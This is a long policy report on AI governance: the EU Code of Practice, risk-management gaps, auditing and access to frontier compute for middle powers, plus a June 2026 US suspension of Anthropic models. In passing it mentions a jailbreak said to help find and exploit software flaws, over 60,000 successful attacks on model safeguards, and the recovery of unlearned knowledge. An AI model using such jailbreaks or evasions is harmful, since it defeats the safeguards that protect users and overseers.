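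The Act's duties for GPAI providers began on 2 August 2025. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now request information, demand access to a model or have one recalled. The Commission has had these powers for only four months, too short a time to show how strictly it will use them. In *From Code to Compliance*, Prović (2025) expected the Code's success to depend on political will and on enforcers having enough capacity.

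### How much of the Code comes from Oxford?

An Oxford researcher helped lead the drafting of the part of the Code closest to AIGI's research. It is much harder to show that a particular Oxford paper changed the text, and most of AIGI's papers on the subject came out too late to influence it.

| Work | Date | Could it have shaped the final Code of 10 July 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| Heim and Koessler's paper on compute | May 2024 | Yes, but the EU had already chosen its compute threshold |
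| AIGI's meeting on risk tiers | By March 2025 | Yes |
| *Risk Tiers* report | 16 June 2025 | Only in the last few weeks |
| Mapping of company practice | 11 July 2025 | Only if drafters saw it before publication |
| Survey on thresholds | Answers in autumn 2024, published 29 August 2025 | Only if drafters saw early results |
| Comparison with international standards | October 2025 | Not the report, though the meeting behind it took place by March |

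The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote in a March 2025 newsletter that its meeting on risk tiers "drew on, and fed into" the drafting of the Code. Ziosi's position makes this plausible, but the newsletter gives no example of a clause that changed as a result.

The Code's requirement for measurable thresholds resembles what Oxford researchers were recommending, but SaferAI, a French organisation that grades companies' safety frameworks, wanted much the same thing, and both groups borrowed the idea from older industries. Oxford can fairly claim a part in the drafting, but the public evidence doesn't show that it was responsible for any specific provision.

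### What companies already promised

In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the safety and security measures in the code's third draft with what leading AI companies had already published. For most measures, they found relevant passages in documents from at least five companies.

This weakens the complaint that the Code makes unheard-of demands, but it doesn't show that the companies were complying. A policy passage may be vaguer than the measure it matches, and a company may not follow its own policy. The researchers stress that they were not judging legal compliance.

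### What counts as "state of the art"?

Several important requirements in the Code set the "state of the art" as the standard for companies to meet. The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that neither the Act nor the Code specifies what makes a practice state of the art, who should help decide, or how to resolve competing claims.

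Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026), who include Ziosi and Robert Trager, argue that a wider community of experts, not just the leading developers, should establish the "state of the art" through a continuing process. Evaluators, academics and standards bodies could then recognise a better method before most companies had adopted it. A company might argue that the term means whatever the leading developers do, but that reading would lower the legal standard if they all stopped using outside testers.

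This reading is more sensible, because companies bound by a rule should not be able to weaken it by doing less. It would also give more influence to the kinds of organisation that employ the paper's authors. Companies could reasonably object if experts imposed a method that nobody had tried on a large model, so the process would need evidence that a method works in practice and a way to settle disputes.

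### The largest gaps

Even a company that fully met the state of the art could not be sure that its model was safe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the evidence that AI risk management works in practice as limited. In *Open Problems*, Ziosi and colleagues find unsolved problems in every step of risk management they cover. They sort these problems into three kinds: scientific disagreements, conflicts between AI practice and established risk management, and failures to do things people already agree on.

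Risks are hard to identify because there is little history to learn from. People report AI incidents voluntarily, so databases contain the ones that attract attention rather than the most likely or most serious. Companies also look more closely at what a model can do than at how people will use it, even though the same model may be much more dangerous with access to a bank account than in a chat window.

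Small changes in the wording of a test can change its result considerably. Nuclear engineers use long records of how often parts fail to model how individual faults could combine to cause an accident. AI researchers have begun to build similar models, especially for cyberattacks, but have to rely on expert judgement for rare disasters.

Nobody has agreed on how to decide whether a model's combined risk is acceptable, even when its risks of cyberattacks, manipulation and helping to make weapons are each acceptable on their own. Nor is there agreement on whether one unacceptable risk should be enough to stop a release. Outsiders also know very little about how companies decide to use a new model internally, although the most advanced systems are often used there first.

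Safety engineers prefer to remove a danger from the design instead of putting a guard around it. The nearest equivalent for AI is leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Early evidence suggests that this can prevent a model from learning complex scientific subjects but does not reliably remove simpler tendencies, such as producing abusive text. Researchers can also try to make a trained model "unlearn" something, but attackers can often recover what was removed. Developers therefore depend heavily on guards, but in one public competition people found more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from companies including Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

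The paper offers no solutions, and it warns against assuming that a subject has few problems just because few are listed. Researchers may have studied it too little to know what is wrong.

### Who should develop and run the tests?

AI companies know their models best but have an interest in passing their own tests. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI) published two papers on how to divide the work of testing models, one on who should run evaluations and audits and one on who should develop them. The first uses case studies of other high-risk industries. In the second, AIGI lists conflicts of interest and the need for specialist skills and information among the main difficulties. It also notes that developing a test and running it can be hard to separate.

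The best way to divide the testing probably depends on the danger. Governments are well placed to develop tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons, because they hold secret information that they would not share with a company. Companies can more easily build tests that need constant access to an unfinished model. Independent organisations could then repeat some of both kinds of test. In the survey on thresholds, experts preferred accredited third parties (1.28) to state bodies (0.89) or the companies themselves (0.79) for checking whether a model had crossed a threshold.

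An outside auditor is not necessarily independent. In many early audits, the developer chose and paid the auditor, decided what to examine, and could sometimes stop the auditor from publishing unfavorable results. Ziosi and colleagues discuss several proposed remedies, including a shared fund for audits, rotating auditors assigned by the regulator, and a legal right to publish critical findings.

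An auditor who sees only a model's answers will miss some risks, but one who can examine its internal workings might leak or steal valuable secrets. Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer who knew them could train its model to pass. A secure facility could in principle protect both sides' secrets, much like the neutral data centre that AIGI's researchers propose for checking compliance with treaties.

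### Lessons from aviation and nuclear power

Aviation and nuclear companies have improved safety partly by working together through industry bodies. In a 2025 paper on voluntary initiatives, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative presents this cooperation as a source of lessons for AI. A company has good reason to help its competitors avoid accidents, because one crash or meltdown can turn the public against the whole industry.

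AI companies have a similar shared interest, but two differences make the comparison less encouraging. Airlines and nuclear operators work with mature technology and can learn from a long record of accidents and near misses. They also have regulators who set limits; the US Federal Aviation Administration, not Boeing or Airbus, decides how often a catastrophic failure may occur. Voluntary cooperation can help companies stay within such a limit, but it is a poor substitute for one.

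### Insurers and investors

AIGI has also published papers on insurance (2024) and on investors (2026). An insurer can reward safety by charging safer developers less. If a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing €10 billion in damage, the insurer must charge at least €100 million a year to cover the expected loss. A safeguard that halved the chance would cut the premium by about €50 million a year, so the developer would have a financial reason to adopt it even if no law required it.

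This works only if the price is roughly right. If the true chance is 0.1%, a fair premium is only €10 million, and insurers have little evidence to tell the two apart. They also can't pay for a disaster that costs more than they own. Insurance is therefore better suited to frequent, moderate harms, such as errors in business software, than to the catastrophes that AIGI mostly studies. Governments could extend it by requiring cover up to a certain amount and dealing with larger losses themselves.

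Investors can ask for information that the public never sees and refuse to fund a company that won't provide it. But shareholders in an AI company profit if it releases products quickly, while much of the harm from an accident would fall on other people. Pension funds have a stronger reason to be careful because they own shares in companies across most of the economy and would lose money if an AI failure damaged it.

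### Could early standards lock in weak practice?

If people write a standard before they understand a technology, it may preserve their early mistakes. Companies could build their procedures around the standard, train staff to follow it and then resist changes to it. If ISO adopted a standard in 2027 that relied on today's capability tests, its next regular review might not come until 2032. Until then, a company could cite its certificate as proof that it was careful. The mapping of company practice gives this objection some support, because a code based largely on existing promises could make those promises the most that companies do.

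The usual reply is that waiting is also risky, because without common rules each company's own framework becomes the standard, and the company can change it whenever it likes. Good rules can also avoid prescribing a particular technique. A rule requiring all developers to justify their thresholds and connect them to the likelihood and severity of harm should still make sense after today's tests are obsolete. Participants in the threshold survey also agreed that thresholds should be "future-proof", which the researchers took to mean frequently updated.

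The reply works well for rules about process, but less well for detailed technical standards, which auditors need to treat companies consistently. As a compromise, the Code requires state-of-the-art methods but doesn't specify most of them. The requirements can therefore rise without new legislation, provided the AI Office is willing to tell a company that its methods are no longer good enough.

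## Who will have access to advanced AI?

American and Chinese companies develop almost all frontier models, and their governments can decide who abroad may use them. AIGI researchers have written about what this means for middle powers (technologically advanced countries other than the United States and China), for poorer countries, and for people who can afford only a basic AI service.

### British data centres, foreign control

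In July 2026, AIGI's researchers told British MPs that the UK hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%. The Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) gives both figures without explaining how the researchers calculated them. The 4% figure presumably counts chips located in the UK. The 0.1% figure must exclude chips in data centres that foreign companies own or run, but it can't also exclude chips that foreign companies supplied, because Britain's public AI computers use American chips and the result would be close to zero.

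The School's phrase "only around 0.1% of it" much more likely refers to the world's AI capacity than to Britain's. Isambard-AI in Bristol, the UK's main public AI supercomputer, has about 5,400 chips. If they were 0.1% of the British total, Britain would have 5.4 million AI chips, more than Nvidia shipped to data centres worldwide in 2023. So Britain probably controls about a fortieth of the AI capacity in the country.

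Foreign companies control the rest through a "control plane", the software a cloud company uses to run its machines. When a hospital in Leeds rents a server in London, the control plane checks the hospital's account, chooses a machine, releases the keys that unlock the data and starts the program. If the company's head office in Seattle closes the account, the hospital can no longer use the server. Amro Awad, an Oxford engineer who worked on the figures, warned that servers in the UK "could become unusable" in this way.

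Laws that require companies to keep data inside a country do nothing about this. *Sovereign 2.0* (2026), a paper on cloud systems, therefore proposes judging sovereignty by who would still control the keys, administrator accounts and incident response during a disruption. A British-owned data centre that relied on an American control plane would also fail that test.

### The shutdown of June 2026

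On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreigner use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The US government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, that might help users find and exploit flaws in software. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence. It said the technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it, which other public models could also do. Anthropic had a commercial reason to play the problem down, but it had also let the UK AI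 Security Institute and others test the safeguards before the launch.

The order surprised lawyers. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that a bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it had none. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued.

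The department let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said he could reimpose the restrictions. OpenAI had also limited GPT-5.6 to a few partners at the government's request. The department cleared it for public release on 9 July, according to Information Matters' newsletter *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4* (2026).

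British users therefore lost Fable 5 for nearly three weeks. Americans lost it too, so the episode is weak evidence that Washington would use access to put pressure on an ally. It is much better evidence that Washington can cut an ally off overnight for reasons unrelated to that ally. More data centres in Britain would not have helped, because the order applied to the models, not the chips. *Locked in*, from the British think tank IPPR, mentions a more targeted restriction, in which the United States asked laboratories to hold back new models from the UK AI Security Institute.

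The shutdown exposed a weakness in British policy. In February, the minister Kanishka Narayan had told Parliament that the government's approach was to ensure access to the best models from anywhere in the world while building British capability where it mattered most. His answer appears in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### The case for building frontier models together

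Seven months before the shutdown, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposed that middle powers jointly build their own frontier models. Seven of its 29 authors, including the lead drafter, Charles Martinet, listed AIGI as an affiliation. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, was also an author.

Their first premise is that a few countries have nearly all the compute, with about 75% in the United States, 15% in China and 5% in the EU. In the count they use, the United States has the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, China has 231,000, and the other six G7 countries have 79,000 between them. The total, about 1.4 million, is far fewer than Nvidia ships in a year, so the count must cover only some of the world's chips. It is also hard to reconcile with the 4% for Britain alone, which probably comes from a different count.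 But only an enormous error would change the conclusion that no middle power is close to the United States.

The second premise is that a country without its own frontier models has to choose between dependency and weakness. If it adopts foreign models, the supplier can copy its data, raise the price, build in foreign values or cut off access. If it avoids them, its economy and armed forces fall behind. Abecassis and colleagues are especially worried about public services, because people can't choose a different tax office the way a company can change its AI supplier.

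Third, they argue that the alternatives to a partnership are all inadequate:

| Strategy | How close to the frontier? | National control? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy closed models from abroad | Several months behind | No, the supplier can restrict them | Low at first |
| Adopt open-weight models, which anyone can download | More than six months behind | Partial | Low |
| Support a national company | Behind | Partial, and it may need foreign owners | High for each country |
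| Build models jointly | At or near it, if the plan works | Yes, shared with other members | High, but shared |

The fourth premise is that middle powers have enough resources if they pool them. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a shorter version of the argument on an OECD website, compares training a model to writing a book and running it to printing copies. Writing the book costs the same however many people read it, so ten countries can each pay a tenth. Each country can then pay for its own copies.

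Europe has some of the necessary computers. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 AI chips, and the EU plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 each by 2027. Members could also share the cost of data labeled by experts, which is some of the most expensive to get.

Abecassis and colleagues are most optimistic about talent. Of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, and Abecassis and colleagues hope to "call home" many of those who left. The figure is less encouraging than it looks, because it includes people who may have lived in California for decades and because citations are a poor guide to who can run a training project with a hundred thousand chips.

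Finally, they argue that a partnership would not have to spend as much as American companies. DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France had come fairly close to the frontier with less money. A partnership could also concentrate on reliability, which matters more to governments, banks and hospitals than slightly higher benchmark scores.

### Structure, cost and precedents

The partnership would have a few core sites rather than one per member, because researchers work better in large groups. Other data centres could take part remotely. In one method, federated learning, each centre trains on its own data and shares changes to the model, so the data never leaves the country. France's national supercomputing agency and the University of Bristol are already working on this.

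Members could contribute money, computers, data or staff, and would get licences to use the models in return. Governments would oversee the project but leave daily decisions to its managers. Most of the research projects would be small and exploratory, while a few large ones would train the main models and take most of the money.

Abecassis and colleagues project the cost of a leading training run and of the computer cluster that performs it from past growth rates:

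training run in 2028 = $0.48 billion × 2.4³ ≈ $6.6 billion

cluster in 2028 = $3 billion × 1.9³ ≈ $20.6 billion

The first figure leaves out salaries. Both figures cover only one run or one cluster, and a leading laboratory may pay for several a year. The paper warns that the method has serious limitations. It projects that the infrastructure will cost tens of billions of dollars but gives no full budget.

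Abecassis and colleagues offer CERN and Airbus as precedents, though they accept that both would need significant changes to move fast enough. At CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, countries pay in proportion to their means and share the results, but CERN has no commercial rivals racing it to discoveries. Airbus is the better comparison because European governments created it to compete with established American companies, and it succeeded. However, Airbus began in 1970 and did not deliver more aircraft than Boeing until 2003. An airliner can sell for decades, while a frontier model may be out of date within a year.

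### Could middle powers afford it?

Just after the June shutdown, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment published a fuller estimate in *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), which put the cost at about $500 billion over four years. More than half would pay for about three million advanced chips and the data centres to house them, which would use 5 to 6 gigawatts of power. Another $25 billion would buy roughly half of the AI industry in the member countries, mainly for its staff and technology. Leicht says his figures for compute may be well off but should be the right order of magnitude.

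He thinks people who cite the low cost of Chinese models are misled by the price of the final training run. A laboratory also needs computers for failed experiments, later stages of training, and the AI agents that write much of its code. If he is right, the five European gigafactories would provide about a sixth of the chips needed, even if nobody else used them.

Raising the money would be possible. Spread evenly, $500 billion is $125 billion a year, or roughly half of one per cent of the combined output of the EU, Canada and Australia, the members Leicht considers most likely. But Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) puts this year's planned capital spending at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. The whole coalition would spend less than any one of them. The comparison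 somewhat overstates the gap, because those companies also serve huge numbers of customers, which the project would not have to do at first.

The politics may be harder, because the United States could threaten tariffs, reduce military cooperation, or offer one member a generous private deal to leave. Leicht doubts that the UK, Japan or South Korea would join, because they rely on American protection. He suggests that members irreversibly commit most of their money and computers at the start. Abecassis and colleagues also assume that the United States will keep selling chips to the partnership. But a government that refused to let allies use Fable 5 might well refuse to help them build an equivalent, so the project would still depend on the United States during the years when it was most vulnerable.

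Open-weight models raise another question about value for money. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. If a partnership spent $500 billion and ended up six months behind those closed models, its model would be worse than one already available to download for free.

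Abecassis and colleagues reply that governments will stop companies from releasing open models once they become dangerous enough. This has not yet happened to the Chinese models, but it might, and nobody can count on a foreign company to keep giving away its best models. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) adds that the United States has reportedly considered restricting Chinese open models at home. If it asked its allies to do the same, it would control both their main supply of AI and their fallback.

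A model that a country has already downloaded will still run, though. Falling back three months would be a nuisance for most businesses, but it could be serious for people defending a power grid against attackers with the newest models. Middle powers therefore have a strong case for running good open models on computers they control, and a weaker one for spending hundreds of billions on building their own.

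### Cheaper ways to get access

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, advises middle powers against developing frontier models because catching up with the United States looks very hard. It suggests they instead build secure data centres for American AI companies in return for guaranteed access. Leicht also prefers access deals and treats a joint project as a last resort. American companies are short of places to put chips, and a company with billions invested in Britain would have good reason to lobby Washington against cutting Britain off.

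The June shutdown shows the limits of this, because the order stopped Anthropic from serving foreign customers it wanted to keep serving. The Surrey researchers Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski therefore recommend access guarantees between governments instead of commercial contracts. A government can break those guarantees too, but it would be breaking a promise to an ally, which the June order did not do.

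Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, also note that a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much power as Isambard-AI, which draws about 5 megawatts. They call building a "made in the UK" frontier model impossible and would rather see frontier models run on British computers. If Britain held a working copy of a model, it would be protected against a remote switch-off, but the developer would have to trust British security with its most valuable secret. They also argue that a pound spent on basic cybersecurity for power, water and similar services buys more protection today than a pound spent on training a model.

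A country can also specialise. ASML's monopoly on the most advanced chip-printing machines, for example, gives the Netherlands some influence over much larger countries. Chatham House, a British think tank on international affairs, suggests that a country pick one or two such areas, invest in them, and block foreign takeovers of important companies. It calls Google's purchase of the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014 a major strategic loss. But few countries have a company like ASML, and nobody knows which company will be the next to gain such a position.

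Besides specialising, Chatham House describes aligning with a superpower, sharing resources with other middle powers, and hedging by using several suppliers. It doesn't rank specialising above the others, and a country could combine them, for example by building data centres for American companies while keeping a Chinese or French open model ready. Chatham House has since urged Britain to help middle powers cooperate, in *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026).

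### Would another developer make the race worse?

Forethought lists more intense competition and a greater risk of war among the drawbacks of having more strong powers. A partnership that reached the frontier would give the leading companies one more close rival, and Emery-Xu and colleagues' race model predicts the most risk-taking in that situation. The partnership would also have to deal with 10 or 20 governments impatient for a return on their money.

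Abecassis and colleagues think the partnership would help because it would not have to please shareholders and could attract safety-minded researchers from companies that cut corners. They also think it would give its members more influence in negotiations over AI treaties. Forethought similarly accepts that middle powers with more influence could press the United States and China to slow down.

These benefits are plausible, but the most important ones depend on the partnership catching up with the leaders. Catching up will give it influence over them but also frighten them into racing, whereas staying a year behind will not frighten them or give it much influence. A joint institute that tested other people's models and ran open ones would avoid most of this problem and cost far less.

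### What poorer countries would get

Most countries have no prospect of joining a project like this, and the Oxford Internet Institute's census found no public cloud AI chips in most of them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative has published *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (December 2025), on how to balance wider access against safety, and *Equitable Compute Cooperation and the Role of the G20* (September 2026).

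The conflict between access and safety depends on what richer countries share. Suppose a developer lets a health ministry in Malawi use its model over the internet. This is the safest arrangement for the developer because it can block dangerous requests, but the least dependable for the ministry because the developer can withdraw the service, as Anthropic did in June. If the developer gives the ministry the model's weights instead, it can't take them back or make sure that the safeguards stay in place. Sharing chips lets local researchers build what their country needs, but outsiders can't easily see how the chips are used.

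Giving countries access to models over the internet is still the obvious place to start. The developer has already paid for the training, so serving another country adds only the cost of computing for its requests. Recipients could reduce their dependence by signing up with several suppliers and keeping an open model in reserve. AIGI's earlier certification proposal would also require a country to have adequate safety rules before it could receive chips.

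The G20 is a sensible place to discuss compute because its members include the United States and China, which have most of the chips, as well as India, Brazil, South Africa and the African Union. But it works by consensus and can't require anyone to share. A promise of computing time from a few willing members might help a university in Nairobi more than a declaration by all of them.

### Agentic inequality

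Differences in access also matter within countries. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal for its user by planning and taking actions, such as filling in forms or haggling over a price. Matthew Sharp and other researchers describe "agentic inequality" in an article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, which the Oxford Martin School's *AI agents could give everyone a lawyer, an accountant and a negotiator* summarises. People's agents can differ in three ways:

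- Availability: some people have no agent because of cost, language, poor digital skills or where they live.
- Quality: some agents reason better, make fewer mistakes and connect to more services.
- Quantity: some people can run hundreds of agents at once, which is more like directing a workforce than using a tool.

Sharp and colleagues cite an experiment in which a team led by Stanford researchers had AI agents negotiate over real products. Buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more, and sellers with weaker agents lost up to 14% of their profit. At those rates, a buyer would pay about £300 more for a £15,000 car, and a dealer who expected to make £1,000 would lose up to £140. These sums are modest for one deal but would add up for somebody whose agent also negotiated their rent, insurance and salary.

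The number of agents matters much more in some situations than in others. Suppose sellers would quote prices spread evenly between £900 and £1,100, and each agent gets one quote. The lowest price that a buyer with n agents can expect is

900 + 200 / (n + 1)

With one agent, the average price is £1,000. With nine it is £920, and with 99 it is £902. Nearly all of the benefit comes from the first few agents, so a public service that gave everyone a few would remove most of the disadvantage of having fewer than other people.

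A contest works differently. If two people want the last concert ticket and every agent is equally likely to reach it first, a person with 99 agents will beat a person with one agent 99% of the time. Giving each person nine more agents would still leave the first with a 92% chance of winning. Here the better remedy is a rule that limits each person to one attempt.

The researchers expect most people to have basic agents, but they expect access to differ most for the most valuable uses. They also think agents could reduce inequality. Someone who could never afford a lawyer gains more from a competent legal agent than someone who already employs several. Whether agents narrow or widen inequality overall will depend on prices, how platforms treat outside agents, and what governments provide.

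### A tax on tokens

AIGI's researchers have also proposed taxing the use of AI through a token tax, a charge on the tokens a customer buys from an AI company. The company would add the tax to the bill, as a shop adds sales tax, and pay it to the government of the customer's country. A country with no frontier laboratory could therefore raise money from foreign models and spend it on public agents or on people who had lost their jobs.

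Suppose a British firm replaces an employee with agents that use two billion tokens a year. The government used to collect £8,000 a year in tax on the employee's pay. To replace that, it would have to charge

£8,000 / 2,000 million tokens = £4 per million tokens

If the AI company charges £5 per million, the tax raises the price by 80%. An increase that large would give the firm a good reason to avoid it, and it would have several ways to do so:

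- It could run an open-weight model on its own chips, so that there would be no sale to tax.
- It could buy the tokens through a subsidiary in a country without the tax.
- It could buy a finished product, such as a translated contract, instead of tokens.
- Its supplier could redesign its tokens so that each one held more text.

Governments could block some of these routes. They could tax the money customers spend instead of the number of tokens, which would block the last one. They could also make firms declare services bought abroad, as many governments already do for value-added tax, and ask cloud companies to report customers who run large models on rented chips. Firms with their own chips would still be hard to catch. Big firms are the most likely to have them, so small businesses might pay most of the tax.

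Taxing each token would also discourage useful work. A charity that used agents to help people appeal against benefit decisions would pay the same rate as a bank. A tax-free allowance for small users would help. Governments could tax profits instead, which would discourage less use, but the largest profits would probably be in the United States, where the countries that most needed the money could not tax them.

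### Governments with too much access

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative deals with the opposite danger in *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (2025). East Germany's secret police needed about 90,000 staff and well over 100,000 informers to watch 16 million people, and many of those employees could have refused, leaked information or done the job badly. If each of those 16 million people wrote 2,000 tokens of messages a day, a model that cost $1 per million tokens could read all the messages for $32,000 a day, or about $12 million a year. Almost any government could afford that, and an ordinary open-weight model would be enough. Export limits on frontier models would therefore do little to prevent such surveillance. Encryption that stops the government from reading messages, and courts that can punish officials for reading them, would do more.

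## Has the research influenced UK policy?

AIGI addresses much of its advice to the British government, and people with Oxford connections have held senior jobs in British AI policy since 2023. There is little public evidence, however, that AIGI's research has changed a decision. Evidence of influence comes in four grades:

- Presence: the researchers gave evidence, briefed politicians or spoke alongside officials.
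- Posts: the researchers or their colleagues held jobs in government.
- Match: an official document cites their work or reaches the same conclusion.
- Difference: without them, the government would probably have made another decision.

A match means much more when the idea is unusual. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that researchers influenced an official report, then finds that its conclusion agrees with theirs. If the conclusion was so popular that the report had an 80% chance of reaching it anyway, and a 95% chance with the researchers' help, the estimate rises only to

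0.2 × 0.95 / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 23%

If the report repeats an odd proposal that had a 5% chance of appearing without the researchers and a 50% chance with them, the estimate rises to about 71%. But most matches between Oxford's work and British policy are on popular ideas.

| Case | Presence | Posts | Match | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maike Osborne's evidence to MPs, 2023 | Yes | No | Yes, on a point many others made | Not shown |
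| Henry de Zoete in Downing Street, until July 2024 | Yes | Yes, before he joined AIGI | Does not apply | Probably, but not because of AIGI |
| Nitarshan Rajkumar as a ministerial adviser | Yes | Yes, before he joined AIGI | Does not apply | Possibly, but not because of AIGI |
| Former FHI staff and Oxford academics at AISI | Yes | Yes | Not shown | Plausible for the people, not shown for the research |
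| De Zoete as director of AISI, from August 2026 | Yes | Yes, after he joined AIGI | Only on general warnings | Too early to tell |
| AIGI's papers on AISI | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Evidence Week, July 2026 | Yes | No | Yes, but the briefing came too late to be the cause | No |
| AIGI's paper on the frontier AI bill, 2024 | Not shown | Not shown | Partial | No, the government has not introduced the bill |

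### An early warning to MPs

Osborne gave evidence to the Commons science committee in early 2023, several months before AIGI existed. The committee's interim report that August listed a possible threat to human life among twelve challenges for AI governance. By then Geoffrey Hinton had publicly warned about AI and the open letter calling for a pause had appeared, so the committee would very likely have raised the subject without Osborne's evidence. The early warning may have made MPs readier to listen to later ones, but that is a much weaker form of influence than changing a decision.

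### Between Downing Street and Oxford

Henry de Zoete had far more influence on policy than a witness can have, but much of it before he came to Oxford. He advised the Prime Minister on AI until July 2024. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*, he led the UK's approach to AI, including the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023 and the creation of AISI. He was also joint lead negotiator for the Seoul summit. He later became a senior adviser and visiting fellow at AIGI.

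AIGI was two months old and had published almost nothing when the government founded AISI. In this case the government influenced Oxford, because AIGI gained an adviser who knew from experience how ministers deal with AI companies.

Nitarshan Rajkumar's path was similar. He was a senior policy adviser to the Science Secretary, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI) credits him with co-founding AISI and co-creating both the AI summit and the UK's supercomputing programme. He became a visiting fellow at AIGI only after this work. Britain might have founded AISI later or given it a different role without de Zoete and Rajkumar, but AIGI can't count their influence as a result of its own research.

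De Zoete returned to government in March 2026 as a part-time AI and investment adviser in the civil service, Trendall (2026) reported in *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*. AIGI's website still listed him in April. In August he became director of AISI, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

Oxford may have helped him keep up with the research between jobs, but it probably isn't why he got those jobs. He had worked for Michael Gove when Gove was Education Secretary, run the digital side of the Vote Leave campaign and founded a technology company. He had also helped set up the institute he now directs.

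His new post gives him direct access to the Prime Minister. On 30 November AISI published the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), by de Zoete and Burnikell. Burnham read parts of it to Parliament's Liaison Committee the same day, in reply to a question from the Labour MP Liam Byrne, who published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). In the letter, AISI warned that AI companies were now using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), AISI also told Burnham that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work for more powerful systems.

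Osborne and Fazl Barez had made a similar argument about measurement in September. But AISI tests frontier models itself and has its own researchers, so it could easily have reached this view without them. The international standards that AISI is due to publish before the G20 meeting in Miami will be stronger evidence of influence if they use AIGI's particular ideas about risk tiers or the "state of the art", because much of the field would endorse the warning anyway.

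### Other Oxford people at AISI

Jade Leung was on FHI's early governance team and later led governance work at OpenAI. She was AISI's chief technology officer by February 2025, when she and Robert Trager spoke on panels in Paris. That August she also became AI adviser to Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister. She would report directly to him and to the Science Secretary, and divide her time between Downing Street and AISI, according to *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (Markson, 2025).

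Two Oxford academics from outside FHI's governance group took senior research posts at AISI or the taskforce that became it. Yarin Gal, a computer scientist, became the taskforce's first research director in September 2023. Christopher Summerfield, a neuroscientist, was a research director at AISI by 2024.

AISI's earlier directors came from elsewhere in government. The first, Oliver Ilott, left in 2025 for a more senior job in the department that houses AISI. His interim replacement had run AI work at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*.

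Leung's career is good evidence that FHI was a useful training ground. In 2023 the government suddenly needed people who had spent years thinking about how to govern advanced AI, and there were few of them. It would probably have built AISI without her, but with less expertise. But it's hard to separate what she learned at FHI from what she learned at OpenAI, where she was much closer to the models.

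The Oxford Martin School lists affiliates' posts at AISI under "translating research into regulation", although AISI is not a regulator.

### Advice on AISI itself

AIGI has also published advice on what AISI should do. By December 2024 it had published a paper on the roles of AI safety institutes in domestic and international governance. In early 2025 it published a policy brief on how AISI could work with the EU AI Office, which oversees the rules for general-purpose models. The brief sorts relations between the two into four tiers: collaboration, coordination, communication and separation.

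The AI Office and AISI need some separation because the AI Office can enforce the law, while AISI depends on companies' goodwill. A company that lets AISI test an unreleased model might stop if it expected the results to reach a regulator in Brussels. The two bodies could safely develop a test together, but they would have to be careful about sharing the results.

Neither paper obviously corresponds to anything the government did next. Governments had already agreed in May 2024 to link their safety institutes in a network, so the general idea of cooperation did not originate with the 2025 brief. Signs that AISI or the AI Office had organised its work around the four tiers would be much stronger evidence of influence.

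### Evidence Week

The Oxford Martin School's most specific claim is that the conclusions of a report from the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee "closely echo" the research. In July 2026 Trager and the engineer Amro Awad took part in Evidence Week, for which the charity Sense About Science brings researchers to Parliament. They warned that Britain could not rely on access to foreign computing power and models, and proposed building frontier models with other middle powers. The committee published its report the next day, with a similar warning that the UK might not be able to count even on its allies for technology.

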